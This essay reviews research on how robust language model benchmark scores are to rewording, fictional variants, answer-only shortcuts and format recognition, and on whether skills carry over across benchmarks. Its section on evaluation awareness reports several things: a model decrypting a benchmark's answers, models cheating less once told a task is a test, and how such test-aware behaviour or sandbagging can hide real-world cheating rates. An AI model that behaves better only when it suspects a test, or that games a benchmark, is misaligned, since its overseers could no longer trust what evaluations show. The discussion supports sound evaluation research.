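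Claude Sonnet 4.6, the strongest of the nine models, answered 95.7% of the questions correctly with the real texts and 92.3% with the fictional ones. All nine models did significantly worse, by 6.5 to 8.1 percentage points, on questions that required reasoning and had a new answer in the fictional text. Few of these errors came from reciting memorized facts, since the models gave the real-world answer in only 1.0% to 3.2% of them.

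Tighidet and colleagues conclude that familiar content helps models reason in some way other than supplying the answer. But the drops are very similar across models whose overall accuracy on the real texts ranged from 69% to 96%, which could mean the questions are flawed. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the templates, and human reviewers corrected almost half of the question-and-answer pairs. Any remaining mistake in how a template computes its new answer would lower only the fictional score. Consistent with this, only three of the nine models did significantly worse on reasoning questions whose answer stayed the same.

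Another experiment suggests that faulty answers are not the whole explanation. As Tighidet and colleagues replaced more of the facts, accuracy fell until about half were fictional, then partly recovered. Faulty templates should lower accuracy at least as much when all the facts are fictional as when half are. A mixture of real and fictional facts, however, gives the model more chances to confuse facts learned in training with those in the text.

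### Whether unfamiliar tasks are harder for people too

People also make mistakes with rules they rarely use, so a drop in a model's score may only mean that the changed version is harder. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that base 11 has an extra digit and that sums in base 9 tend to be longer. They hypothesize that people given enough time would do about as well with unfamiliar rules as with familiar ones. O'Brien and colleagues have no human baseline either, partly because a person would have to read hundreds of examples. Webb and colleagues did test people, 99 on puzzles that move one letter ahead and 97 on puzzles that move two, but only with the shuffled alphabet. Their results therefore don't show how much the shuffling alone lowers people's scores.

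Comparing one unfamiliar rule with another avoids part of the problem. The models that Wu and colleagues tested added more accurately in bases 8 and 16 than in bases 9 and 11. Base 16 needs six digits beyond 0 to 9 and base 11 needs only one, so if anything base 16 should be harder. But programmers often use bases 8 and 16, so the models had probably seen many more examples of them.

Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest human comparison in *The Riddle Riddle*. They removed the trick from 30 riddles by changing a few words in each. In one riddle, a cowboy arrives on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the edited version he leaves on Monday, which needs no explanation. The edits change the solution, so the variants are not isomorphic. Like the hard edits in *MATH-Perturb*, they test whether a model changes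 its approach when the usual one no longer applies.

| | Riddles | Plain versions |
|---|---|---|
| Nine AI models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| 100 people | 50.5% | 80.5% |

People found the plain versions easier, so general difficulty cannot explain why the models did worse on them. About 91% of the models' errors on the plain versions came from looking for a trick that wasn't there. Fascendini and colleagues also showed each model the first 40% of every riddle and asked it to continue the text. The better a model could reproduce a riddle, the more likely it was to solve it and the less likely to solve the plain version.

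The models had to answer without a reasoning mode and explain their answers in one sentence, while the human participants had no time limit. More reasoning might have helped the models catch their mistakes. Even so, Gemini 3.1 Pro took most of the plain questions at face value and got 91% of all questions right.

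## Rewording and reformatting the same question

A surface perturbation changes how a question looks but not what it asks, so the correct answer and the way to find it stay the same. One question in MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of academic subjects, describes Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more to survival than others and asks which approach expresses it. The answer is option D, "Hierarchy of needs". A tester could change the question in any of these ways:

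| Change | Example |
|---|---|
| Typos | "Maslow" becomes "Malsow" |
| Synonyms | "motives" becomes "motivations" |
| Sentence structure | "Maslow proposed the idea" becomes "the idea was proposed by Maslow" |
| Option order | "Hierarchy of needs" moves from D to A |
| Answer format | The model writes an answer instead of choosing a letter |
| Prompt template | "Choose the best answer" becomes "Reply with one letter" |

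Reordering the options preserves the meaning unless one of them is something like "both A and B". Replacing words with synonyms is riskier. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (Kostić, Fallon and colleagues, 2026), a language model reworded the Maslow question and changed "Hierarchy of needs" to "Ladder of necessities". The original phrase is the name of Maslow's theory, so a student who had learned the theory might not recognize the new phrase.

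Changing the answer format changes the task, because recognizing a correct answer is usually easier than producing one. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy was 11.0 points higher on multiple-choice questions than on free-response versions, and GPT-4o mini's was 21.3 points higher.

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) counts a change as meaning-preserving if the correct answer stays the same and the question still contains everything needed to find it. GPT-5 checked 2,400 questions altered in the four ways most likely to break this standard (typos, deleted minor words, merged words and split words) and found that five did not meet it. Three experts checked a smaller sample, and GPT-5 agreed with them 94% of the time.

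This check shows that the questions can still be answered, but not that they are as easy to read. At the default setting, the program puts typos in about half of the words, which would slow most people down too.

### Separating hard questions from unlucky wordings

Suppose a model answers two questions, each worded four ways, and gets four of the eight answers right. If all four correct answers are to the same question, the wording made no difference. If two are to each question, the questions were equally hard for the model, and whether it answered correctly depended on wording or chance.

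Brittlebench extends this idea to whole benchmarks. Let *p* be the share of a question's wordings that the model answers correctly. If a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the variance of all the results is the variance of *p* across questions, which reflects differences in difficulty, plus the average of *p*(1 − *p*), which reflects differences between wordings of the same question. The brittleness score is the second part divided by the total.

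The score was about one half for most of the open-weight models (those whose parameters are public) and more than a quarter for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. A model with 80% accuracy would have a score of one half if, for example, it always solved 64% of the questions, never solved 4%, and solved the other 32% in half their wordings.

These scores are upper limits on the effect of wording. Romanou and colleagues ran each version only once, so an answer that would have changed anyway counts as a change due to wording. The scores also depend on which edits to the questions they chose, and heavier typos would raise them.

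The table gives average accuracy on six multiple-choice benchmarks and the change in percentage points after four of the perturbations. The quotation-mark perturbation adds five marks to each end of the prompt.

| Model | Original | Typos | Irregular spacing | Quotation marks | Synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | −4.3 | −6.5 | −1.9 | −0.1 |
| GPT-5 | 74.0% | −9.3 | −4.5 | −0.8 | −4.8 |
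| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% | −7.5 | −5.5 | −6.7 | −0.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 78.5% | −8.5 | −1.2 | −16.5 | −0.2 |

Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 are no longer the best models, and GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, which probably hurt its results. But reasoning may not help much. In a separate test on three of the most damaging changes, Claude's average drop in score only shrank from 2.8 points to 2.4 when it wrote out its reasoning.

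Some drops in score have little to do with understanding the question. On the programming benchmark HumanEval, Qwen3 32B's score fell from 37.2% to 0.9% on average when the prompts had typos or spacing errors. Models copied the errors into their programs, for example by writing "i nt" for the function `int`, so the code would not run even when its logic was right.

### Changing the words or the sentence structure

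Kostić and colleagues tested 23 models on three benchmarks: MMLU, SQuAD (finding answers in Wikipedia passages) and AMEGA (written answers about medical cases, scored out of 50). They changed either the words or the sentence structure.

| Benchmark | Average loss with synonyms | Average loss with new sentence structure |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.7 points | 1.6 points |
| SQuAD | 3.4 points | 2.7 points |
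| AMEGA | 1.3 points | 0.5 points |

Kostić and colleagues conclude that models rely more on surface word patterns than on an abstract understanding of grammar. But bad synonyms may explain part of the large drop in MMLU scores. In Brittlebench, three people rated a sample of the paraphrases and found nearly all of them good, and synonyms lowered most models' scores by less than a point. Kostić and colleagues report no such check, and their program also rewrote the answer options, as the Maslow example shows.

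They also found that larger models lost more accuracy on MMLU, and took this as evidence that size does not make models more robust. Faulty questions would produce the same pattern, because a model can only lose points on questions it would otherwise have solved. Suppose the rewording made one question in six unanswerable and models guessed on those. A model with 86% accuracy would then lose about 10 points, and one with 39% would lose about 2. The actual losses at those levels were 9.7 points for GPT-OSS-120b and 2.7 for Gemma 3 1B. The larger models may therefore have been no more fragile than the smaller ones, though this doesn't prove that a sixth of the questions were faulty.

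Paraphrasing can also make a question easier. Llama 3.1 8B scored 2.7 points higher with synonyms in Brittlebench, perhaps because GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases in more standard language. *perturber* (2026), which describes a service for altering prompts, calls free paraphrasing a confounded test for this reason.

The effect on rankings depends on the measure. In Brittlebench, a single change altered the order of six open-weight models in 63% of cases, but a swap between two neighboring models was enough to count. Kostić and colleagues compared rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one reverses the other. Tau was at least 0.98 on MMLU and at least 0.87 on the other two benchmarks. With 23 models, a tau of 0.87 means that about 16 of the 253 pairs changed order. The overall order was mostly preserved, but a model could easily lose a narrow lead.

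### Correct answers marked wrong

Many testing programs take the option to which the model gives the highest probability as its answer, instead of reading what the model writes. A model about to write "The correct answer is B" may give a low probability to starting with any of the letters, and the program can then pick the wrong one.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, found that this type of scoring causes much of the reported sensitivity to prompts. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another model judged the written answers instead, the standard deviation fell to about half a point. Using the model judge also raised the average correlation between rankings of the four open-weight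 models under different templates from 0.30 to 0.92.

A program can sometimes replace a model judge. On MATH, one that recognized equivalent mathematical expressions gave results about as stable as the judge's. For tests that score options by probability, *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) proposes scoring each option by its best paraphrase, so that a model loses less credit for assigning more probability to a different wording.

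But the templates affected individual answers. Human graders checked one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. For 73% of the questions, the answers were either all correct or all wrong. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, this was true of only 52%. Average accuracy can hold steady while many answers change, because the gains and losses cancel out.

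Hua and colleagues also left the questions unchanged and varied only the instructions and answer format, so their results can't explain away the effects of typos and synonyms. But strict scoring may have contributed to some of the losses Brittlebench reported, because its program accepted only a letter inside a specified tag.

### Less sensitivity on easier tasks

Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, argue that sensitivity mostly disappears once a model has mastered a task. They tested nine open-weight models on 100 questions from each of six datasets, using 24 combinations of prompt wording, number of worked examples, random noise and temperature (the randomness in choosing each word). They counted a model as consistent on a question only if it gave the same answer all 24 times.

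Accuracy accounted for 92.4% of the variation in consistency. On IMDB, where the task is to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, the models were 95% to 97% accurate and consistent on 81% to 94% of the reviews. If their mistakes had fallen at random across the 24 combinations, they would have been consistent on only 33% to 54%. Most of the mistakes must therefore have been on a few difficult reviews.

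Consistency depends on more than accuracy. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, two OpenAI models differed by one point in accuracy, but the larger was consistent on 78% of the questions and the smaller on 56%.

Even allowing for both of these criticisms, small changes in the prompt often determine whether a model correctly answers a question that is difficult for it. Better scoring does remove much of the movement in average scores, and a model that has mastered a task will usually succeed however the tester words it.

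### Answering without the question

Testers can also remove the question and show only the answer options. A model that needs the question should then do no better than chance, which is 25% with four options.

In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave four models the answer options from three benchmarks without the questions. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the model beat a strategy of always choosing the letter that was most often correct. To check whether the models had memorized the letters, the researchers restored the questions but made all four options identical or blank. The models then did little or no better than that strategy. This rules out much recall of the letters, but the models could still have recalled the answers themselves.

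Newer models can also beat chance without seeing the question. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, found that all 12 models they tested did so, with GPT-5 reaching 55.7% on ARC. The models' written reasoning, which may not fully reflect how they chose, suggests several methods, some of which are poor substitutes for knowledge. For a hidden question about reactions that release heat, Gemini 2.5 Pro saw only the options "car engine", "refrigerator", "frying pan" and "glass bottle". It correctly chose the engine, reasoning that it was the only item not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model chose the glass bottle.

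Other methods use the knowledge that the test is meant to measure. A model may reject an option that is false whatever the question is, or work out what the question must have been. On ARC, models' guesses at the question matched the original's meaning 83% of the time when they chose the right answer and 9% of the time when they chose a wrong one. None of the guesses repeated the original exactly, but the models may have remembered some of the questions. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts an item as having a shortcut only if models can solve it from the options alone and their guess at the question is wrong.

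If a model scores above chance without seeing the question, the options give away some of the answers. That score does not show how often the model relies on those clues when it can also read the question, so a tester can't subtract it from the normal score and call the difference real skill. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about its own results. A small model trained on the options alone reached 41% on MMLU-Pro, where chance is 10%, but scored 23% without that training. The 41% shows how much information the options contain, but not how much of it an ordinary model uses.

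These clues are hard to remove. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) studied 11,990 questions from Ukraine's examination for judges. One asks what a child under 14 may do independently, and its options include "minor everyday transactions" and "various everyday transactions". Someone who knows the civil code can recognize "minor" as the legal term without seeing the question.

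Ovcharov removed every question that Claude Haiku 4.5 could usually answer from the answer options alone. Given only the options for the remaining 8,128 questions, Haiku scored 20.4%, but GPT-5.6 still scored 51.5%. Probes showed no sign that the stronger models were recalling the public question bank.

Part of an above-chance score can also come from a preference for one answer position. Llama 3.1 8B chose A 92% of the time and scored 29.2% on the remaining questions because A was correct more often than the other letters. Ovcharov corrected for this by putting the right answer in each of the four positions in turn, so that a model that ignores the content averages exactly 25%. After this correction, GPT-5.6 still scored 26.5 points above chance.

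Rewording the question leaves clues in the answer options in place. A model that relies on these clues can score equally well on every reworded version, so its variant gap can be zero even though its success is test-specific. Chandak and colleagues recommend removing the options and having a second model compare the written answer with the correct one. On MATH, even a small model made this comparison almost perfectly.

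### Whether a drop after rewording shows memorization

A model that loses points when a question is reworded is fragile, and its original score overstates how well it will do for people who phrase things differently or make typos. But fragility has causes other than memorization. Adding five quotation marks to each end of a prompt doesn't change the question's words, so a model that had memorized the text should still recognize it, but this change lowered Qwen3 8B's score by 16.5 points.

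GPT-5 lost about 5 points when the question was paraphrased, about 4 when the prompt gained a persona or an emotional phrase, and less than 1 when quotation marks were added. On its own, the gap between paraphrasing and adding quotation marks would look more like recall, but adding a persona or an emotional phrase doesn't require any change to the question's own words.

Counting individual failures can also mislead. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) changes names or number formats (such as "$5" to "5 dollars") in 677 GSM8K problems, and counts a "flip" whenever a model solves the original but fails the new version. As with Kutakh's 18 and 5 pairs, the number of flips means little without the number of problems where the model fails the original but solves the new version.

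A steady score doesn't rule out memorization either. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues take their results as a sign of little contamination, because they would expect a contaminated model to do well on the original version and worse on paraphrases. That is true of a model that recalls exact wording, but not of one that recognizes a question in any wording. Their paraphrases also changed only the prompt template for each dataset and left the individual questions as they were, so even a model relying on exact recall might have kept its score.

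A better test applies the same rewording to old questions and to equally difficult ones written after the model was trained. Chen and colleagues tried a test like this with disguised software projects. If the model's score fell clearly more on the old questions, that would be evidence that it had relied on their familiar wording.

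## Recognizing a test by its format

A reworded test question usually still looks like a test question. Testers can therefore confuse three claims about a model: that it does better in a format it has practiced, that it recognizes the prompt as a test, and that this recognition changes how it acts.

A tester can find out whether practice with a format helps a model by asking the same questions in familiar and unfamiliar formats. To check whether the model recognizes tests, the tester can ask it to sort tests from ordinary use. To check whether it acts on that recognition, the tester has to change what the model believes about the situation while keeping the task the same. Each claim needs its own evidence because a model might sort perfectly and still behave the same way everywhere, or do well on multiple-choice questions without recognizing that they come from a test.

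Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, whether or not this changes what it does. A model can do this through format fingerprinting, which means identifying a prompt as a test, or as one particular test, from its layout and phrasing. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model worked out that it was taking BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, and decrypted the answers. These cases are evidence that the model recognized the test and changed its behavior, but not that it recognized the test from its layout.

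### How well models pick out tests

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of how well models recognize tests. They gave nine leading models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. They scored the models by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen transcript of real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1.

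The best score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agentic transcripts, in which a model carries out a task with tools. People did better overall, at about 0.92, according to Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 746 transcripts, using the questions that best drew out each model's ability to recognize tests. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model scored highest within each of the three closed families (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google). The transcripts differ from Needham's, so these scores don't show whether models have caught up with people.

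Part of the score may have little to do with recognizing tests. Much of the test material was short questions and answers, while long coding sessions were more common in real use. A model that called every chat a test and every agentic session real would score 0.60. The models also judged real conversations partly by which model wrote the replies, since all of them rated Claude's replies as more typical of real use than those of GPT or Gemini models.

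The wording of the question also matters. GPT-5.4 almost never labeled tasks from a small version of SWE-bench as tests when asked about the likely motivation behind them, but it nearly always did when asked about their origin. Both answers are reasonable, because the tasks began as real software problems.

A model that can identify a test when asked may not otherwise think about whether it is being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple et al., 2026) cites a comparison by the UK AI Security Institute. When asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of tests and Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. But Opus 4.5 raised the possibility of a test unprompted in 11.0% of interactions, and Opus 4.6 did so in 2.3%. Opus 4.6 may have thought about tests less often while working, or thought about them without writing it down.

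Models' written reasoning shows that noticing a test question is different from suspecting an evaluation. Donnelly and colleagues examined the reasoning of the open model Qwen3.5-27B. On MMLU, it remarked in 34.5% of cases that it was looking at a test question but never that someone was evaluating it. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, it noted a test question in only 0.5% of cases but suspected an evaluation in 14.0%. A variant that no longer looks like an exam question might therefore keep a model from noticing a test question but not from suspecting an evaluation.

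### Crossing purpose with layout

In most collections of transcripts, the tests are laid out like benchmarks and the real requests are casual messages. A model, or a researcher's measuring tool, could then separate the two by layout alone. The remedy is a crossed design, which includes tests and real requests in both layouts. Devbunova filled the four cells like this:

| | Benchmark layout | Casual layout |
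|---|---|---|
| Test | Questions from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K | Opening lines from MuTual, a set of dialogue problems |
| Real use | ShareGPT requests rewritten as test questions | First messages from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations |

Devbunova sorted these prompts with a linear probe instead of asking a model to sort them. A linear probe is a small classifier whose inputs are a model's activations, the thousands of numbers that each layer computes as it processes text. The probe multiplies each number by a weight fitted to labeled examples, adds up the results and gives one label if the total is above a threshold and the other if it is below. A successful probe shows that the activations contain enough information to separate the examples, but not that the model uses this information.

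Devbunova took activations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small and now old model, and trained two probes. The standard probe saw only the usual contrast, benchmark questions against casual real requests, with the lengths matched. The paired probe saw all four cells. The table shows how often each probe labeled prompts as tests:

| Prompts | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|
| Tests in benchmark layout | 98.8% | 98.5% |
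| Tests in casual layout | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Real requests in casual layout | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Real requests in benchmark layout | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe had learned to recognize the layout of a prompt, such as a question followed by four options. Rewriting the real requests in a formal, academic tone without changing their layout had almost no effect on its labels. Earlier studies that trained probes on the usual contrast may have reported layout recognition as evaluation awareness.

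### Whether the second probe learned purpose

Devbunova concludes that the paired probe learned the concept of evaluation, but the probe could have got the same results by learning which collection each prompt came from. Every real request came from ShareGPT and no test did. The prompts used to check the probe came from the same collections as those used to train it, so a probe that picked up on the topics people raise with chatbots would have looked just as successful.

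The prompts contained other clues as well. DeepSeek-V3 wrote all the real requests in benchmark layout, and its phrasing could have distinguished them from genuine benchmark questions. The MuTual lines were shorter than the other prompts. They are also odd examples of tests, because the original problems use the whole dialogue and an opening line alone doesn't test anything. The probe labeled all of these lines as tests, though it is hard to see how it could have detected their purpose.

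The probe also failed on tests from other sources. Devbunova tried both probes on 920 harmful requests from the safety benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench, and neither labeled any as a test. These prompts may be hard to distinguish from what a malicious user would write, but Qwen3.5-27B's output sometimes expressed suspicion about HarmBench, so a probe that had learned what tests have in common should probably have identified a few.

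As a further check, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, trained probes on pairs of prompts with contrasting test and real-use contexts, then applied them to the crossed data. These probes could not have learned to recognize ShareGPT from their training. For ten Gemma models, the probe at the best layer scored between 0.63 and 0.75, but the average over all layers was only 0.46 to 0.60. Picking the best of several dozen layers after seeing the results inflates the best-layer scores. The activations may contain some signal of purpose, but it is much weaker than the paired probe's near-perfect labels suggest.

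A fairer experiment would train a probe on some collections and test it on others. It could also fill the awkward cells with more natural examples, such as multiple-choice homework that students paste into chatbots, which is real use in a benchmark format, and casual messages written by testers.

### Thirty-seven open models

Nayan and colleagues also asked 37 open-weight models directly, counting a model with reasoning on and off as two. The models had 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They first classified 500 chat transcripts from Needham's collection, which had all the usual differences between tests and real use.

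| Classifier | AUROC on chat transcripts |
|---|---|
| People | 0.819 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.789 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.760 |
| Qwen3-14B, the best open model | 0.714 |
| Gemma2-9B-Instruct | 0.676 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.644 |

Twenty-four of the 37 models did significantly better than chance. Post-training mattered more than size. Within a family, the version trained to follow instructions scored 0.05 to 0.17 higher than the pretrained-only version, while a model ten times larger scored about 0.07 higher on average. Switching on a reasoning mode made almost no difference.

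On Devbunova's crossed data, most of this ability disappeared. Gemma2-9B-Instruct fell to 0.508 and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct to 0.491. Both labeled nearly everything in benchmark layout as a test, whatever its origin. Gemma3-1B-Instruct, one of the smallest models, scored highest at 0.622, which suggests its score reflects some quirk of the data more than skill at recognizing tests.

The low scores show that these models rely heavily on layout, but they are weaker evidence that the models cannot recognize purpose. A person would also struggle to identify an isolated line of dialogue as a test, and could reasonably mistake a real request for a test after it had been rewritten as a four-option question. Nayan and colleagues report no human score on the crossed data, so nobody knows what a good score would be.

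### Framing and refusals

To test whether a model's beliefs about a situation affect its behavior, Nayan and colleagues kept requests the same and changed how they presented them. In one experiment, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B answered 2,587 pairs of prompts, each pair describing a situation once as real and once as hypothetical. It refused outright in 16.5% of the real versions and 10.7% of the hypothetical ones, but complied about equally often (11.2% and 11.4%). The hypothetical versions instead produced more replies that the scoring program could not classify, and such replies made up more than 70% of the total.

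In a second experiment, 35 models received harmful requests from HarmBench, with and without an added framing. Another language model judged whether each reply complied.

| Framing | Average compliance |
|---|---|
| Original request | 18.0% |
| "This is a real situation" | 12.2% |
| "A grader will assess your response" | 13.2% |

Telling models that the situation was real made them less compliant, by about as much as telling them about a grader. If they behaved well only when they thought someone was testing them, they should have become more compliant. Either sentence may just make a model more careful. Telling models that the situation was hypothetical hardly changed average compliance, but it raised Qwen2-7B's by 30 points. Calling a situation hypothetical is different from calling it a test, since ordinary users also ask hypothetical questions.

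For every model, Nayan and colleagues compared the original request with each of the four framings they added. Of these 140 comparisons, 21 were statistically significant, but only one was when they scored replies with a cruder method, keyword search. They also checked for noise by running identical harmless prompts, whose results differed by less than one point. This shows that the procedure is stable, but not whether an added sentence unrelated to testing would have had the same effect. The previous section described such effects on ordinary questions.

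### Weak links between the measures

Evaluation awareness may not be a single ability, because models that score high on one measure of it do not reliably score high on others. Nayan and colleagues compared six measures across their models, and only one of the 15 pairwise correlations was significant. Scores on the ordinary chat transcripts had a rank correlation of −0.18 with scores on the crossed data and −0.11 with the strength of the signal that probes found in the activations.

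With 32 to 36 models, correlations below about 0.35 don't reach significance, so some weak relationships may have gone unnoticed. But close agreement is unlikely, since a 95% confidence interval for the first figure runs from roughly −0.5 to 0.2.

The significant correlation was −0.79. Models that were better at telling tests from real use changed their answers less in response to framing, even among models of similar size. Using detection scores to predict which models would behave differently would therefore have put them in the wrong order. Safety training could be the cause, if it makes models both better at detecting tests and firmer in refusing. A model that refuses nearly everything also has little room to change its answers.

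A model's answers do not always reflect the information in its activations either. After Nayan and colleagues reworded prompts from another dataset, Gemma2-9B-Instruct's accuracy at telling whether it was being tested fell from 57.5% to as low as 33.8%. A probe trained on the original wording still separated test prompts from non-test prompts almost perfectly. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026), probes on six open models separated tests from real requests with AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer, but their scores hardly predicted which replies mentioned a test, with correlations below 0.19. At least 93.9% of each model's replies gave no sign of awareness, which left little variation to predict.

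Nayan and colleagues also shifted the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct directly toward the pattern associated with tests, and the model complied with 7.5 percentage points more of the harmful requests. A shift in a random direction did not have this effect. This is better evidence of a causal link than a correlation, although a shift that should have made the model respond as if it were being tested made it less safe. Their claim that random shifts reproduced none of the effects is too strong. Shifting the activations away from the test pattern lowered the model's score on the chat transcripts from 0.676 to 0.601, and a random shift of the same size lowered it to 0.608.

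### Acting on a test

Some recent models change their behavior when told that a task is a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task designed to tempt models into cheating and added one line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate dropped from 34% to 7%. With the same line, the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, dropped only from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days on a single task and calls it very tentative.

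The experiment shows what Fable 5.2 does with the information, but not how often the model would infer it without being told. If the model had already suspected a test and acted on that suspicion in every attempt, the line should have made little difference. *Value Leakage* (2026) makes the same argument about models' bias toward their own values, which shrank greatly in almost all the models tested after a similar note.

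Anthropic has tried to measure recognition by looking for signs of it in the model's activations, without telling the model anything. cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that 43% of Claude Mythos 5.2's transcripts in an automated behavior audit showed the model treating the situation as a test and letting this shape a substantive choice, compared with 35% for Claude Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that the published results do not show whether, or how much, this made the model behave better or worse.

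### Variants that all look like tests

A variant gap cannot reveal this behavior if the model recognizes the original and the variant equally often. Suppose a model cheats at rate *a* on items it recognizes as a test and at rate *b* on the rest. If it recognizes a share *r*₁ of the base items and *r*₂ of the variants, and nothing else differs, then the gap in its cheating rate is (*r*₁ − *r*₂)(*a* − *b*). This is zero when *r*₁ = *r*₂, however much *a* and *b* differ.

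For example, a model might cheat on 5% of the tasks it recognizes as tests and 40% of those it does not. If it recognizes 90% of both the base items and the variants, it will cheat on 8.5% of each. In real use, where it might mistake only 10% of tasks for tests, it would cheat on 36.5%. The tester would see the same cheating rate on the base items and the variants, with no sign that the rate is 28 percentage points higher in real use. The same reasoning applies to sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test of its abilities.

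Changing names, numbers or wording will usually leave the model about as likely to recognize the test as before. A variant can expose the difference only if it looks less like a test to the model. In the example, lowering the recognition rate from 90% to 50% would raise the cheating rate by 14 points. The tester would still have to check that recognition had fallen, and couldn't rely on whether the model mentions a test, because a model that never mentions one may still have recognized it (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026).

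## Whether success carries over to other benchmarks

All the variants described so far keep some features of the test they came from. A tester can also compare scores on tests that different people wrote independently. If a high score on one set of arithmetic problems reflects skill in arithmetic, the model should do well on other sets too, whatever their stories, layout or length. Replacement tests such as GSM1k are only partly independent, because their writers deliberately imitated the original.

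Benchmarks differ in difficulty, so a model that scores 60% on one and 40% on another may still have carried over some of its success. To judge this, the tester needs to know how other models scored on both.

### Finding an unexpected surplus

Here are invented scores for four models on three tests of the same skill:

| | Test A | Test B | Test C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 80 | 70 | 60 |
| Model 2 | 70 | 60 | 50 |
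| Model 3 | 60 | 50 | 40 |
| Model 4 | 60 | 50 | 55 |

The first three models lose 10 points from test A to test B and another 10 from B to C. Model 4 matches model 3 on the first two tests, so a tester would expect it to score 40 on test C, but it scores 55. The extra 15 points are its residual, which is the actual score minus the score predicted from the model's general level.

That general level is an example of a general factor, a single number for each model that predicts its scores on every test as well as one number can. Researchers usually estimate it from all the scores, including any suspicious ones. A simple way to predict a score is to add the model's average to the test's average and subtract the average of the whole table. For model 4 on test C, this predicts 55 + 51.25 − 58.75 = 47.5, and the residual shrinks to 7.5 points. The other half of the surplus has raised the estimates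 of model 4's general level and test C's easiness. If model 4 had illegitimately gained 15 points on all three tests, it would have no residual and would look like a better model.

A residual also has several possible causes. Model 4 may have seen the questions in test C or practiced its format, or it may be good at something that only test C requires.

### One large dimension and a small one

In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, used principal component analysis to look for a general factor in real scores. This method finds the weighted sum of test scores that accounts for the most variation between models, then the weighted sum that accounts for the most of the remaining variation, and so on.

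The first component captured about half the variance. Every benchmark had a positive weight in it, and the larger weights were all between 0.19 and 0.30. Models that scored high on this component therefore tended to do well on everything from graduate-level science questions to software repair.

The second component was only slightly larger than expected from random data. Its weights were positive for tests of carrying out tasks on a computer, and negative for tests of understanding images and video and for very hard mathematics. A colleague who saw the list immediately recognized it as a description of Claude. The five models highest on this component were all versions of Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

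Epoch AI takes this as a small sign that generalization has limits, since Anthropic had concentrated on programming agents and its models had not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product. The weakness did not last. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) mentions the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude. The improvement could be because skills now carry over better or because Anthropic put more work into mathematics.

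Many models had no score on some of the benchmarks, so Epoch AI filled the gaps using the most similar cases in the data. This can make the scores look more regular than they are, and so make the general factor look stronger.

### Shared ability or shared effort

Scores on different tests can also rise together without a shared ability causing it. Among children aged five to fifteen, those with bigger feet read better because foot size and reading ability both increase with age. Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce similar benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and developers work on all of them because customers want them all. In that world, the general factor would partly measure how much a developer had spent.

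The second component is weak evidence for the contingent world, as Epoch AI admits. Developers' heavy spending on specialized training data is better evidence, though such training might also generalize well. Epoch AI suggests testing models on something unusual that they have not trained for and checking whether the scores follow the general factor. This is difficult because outsiders don't know what the models have trained for.

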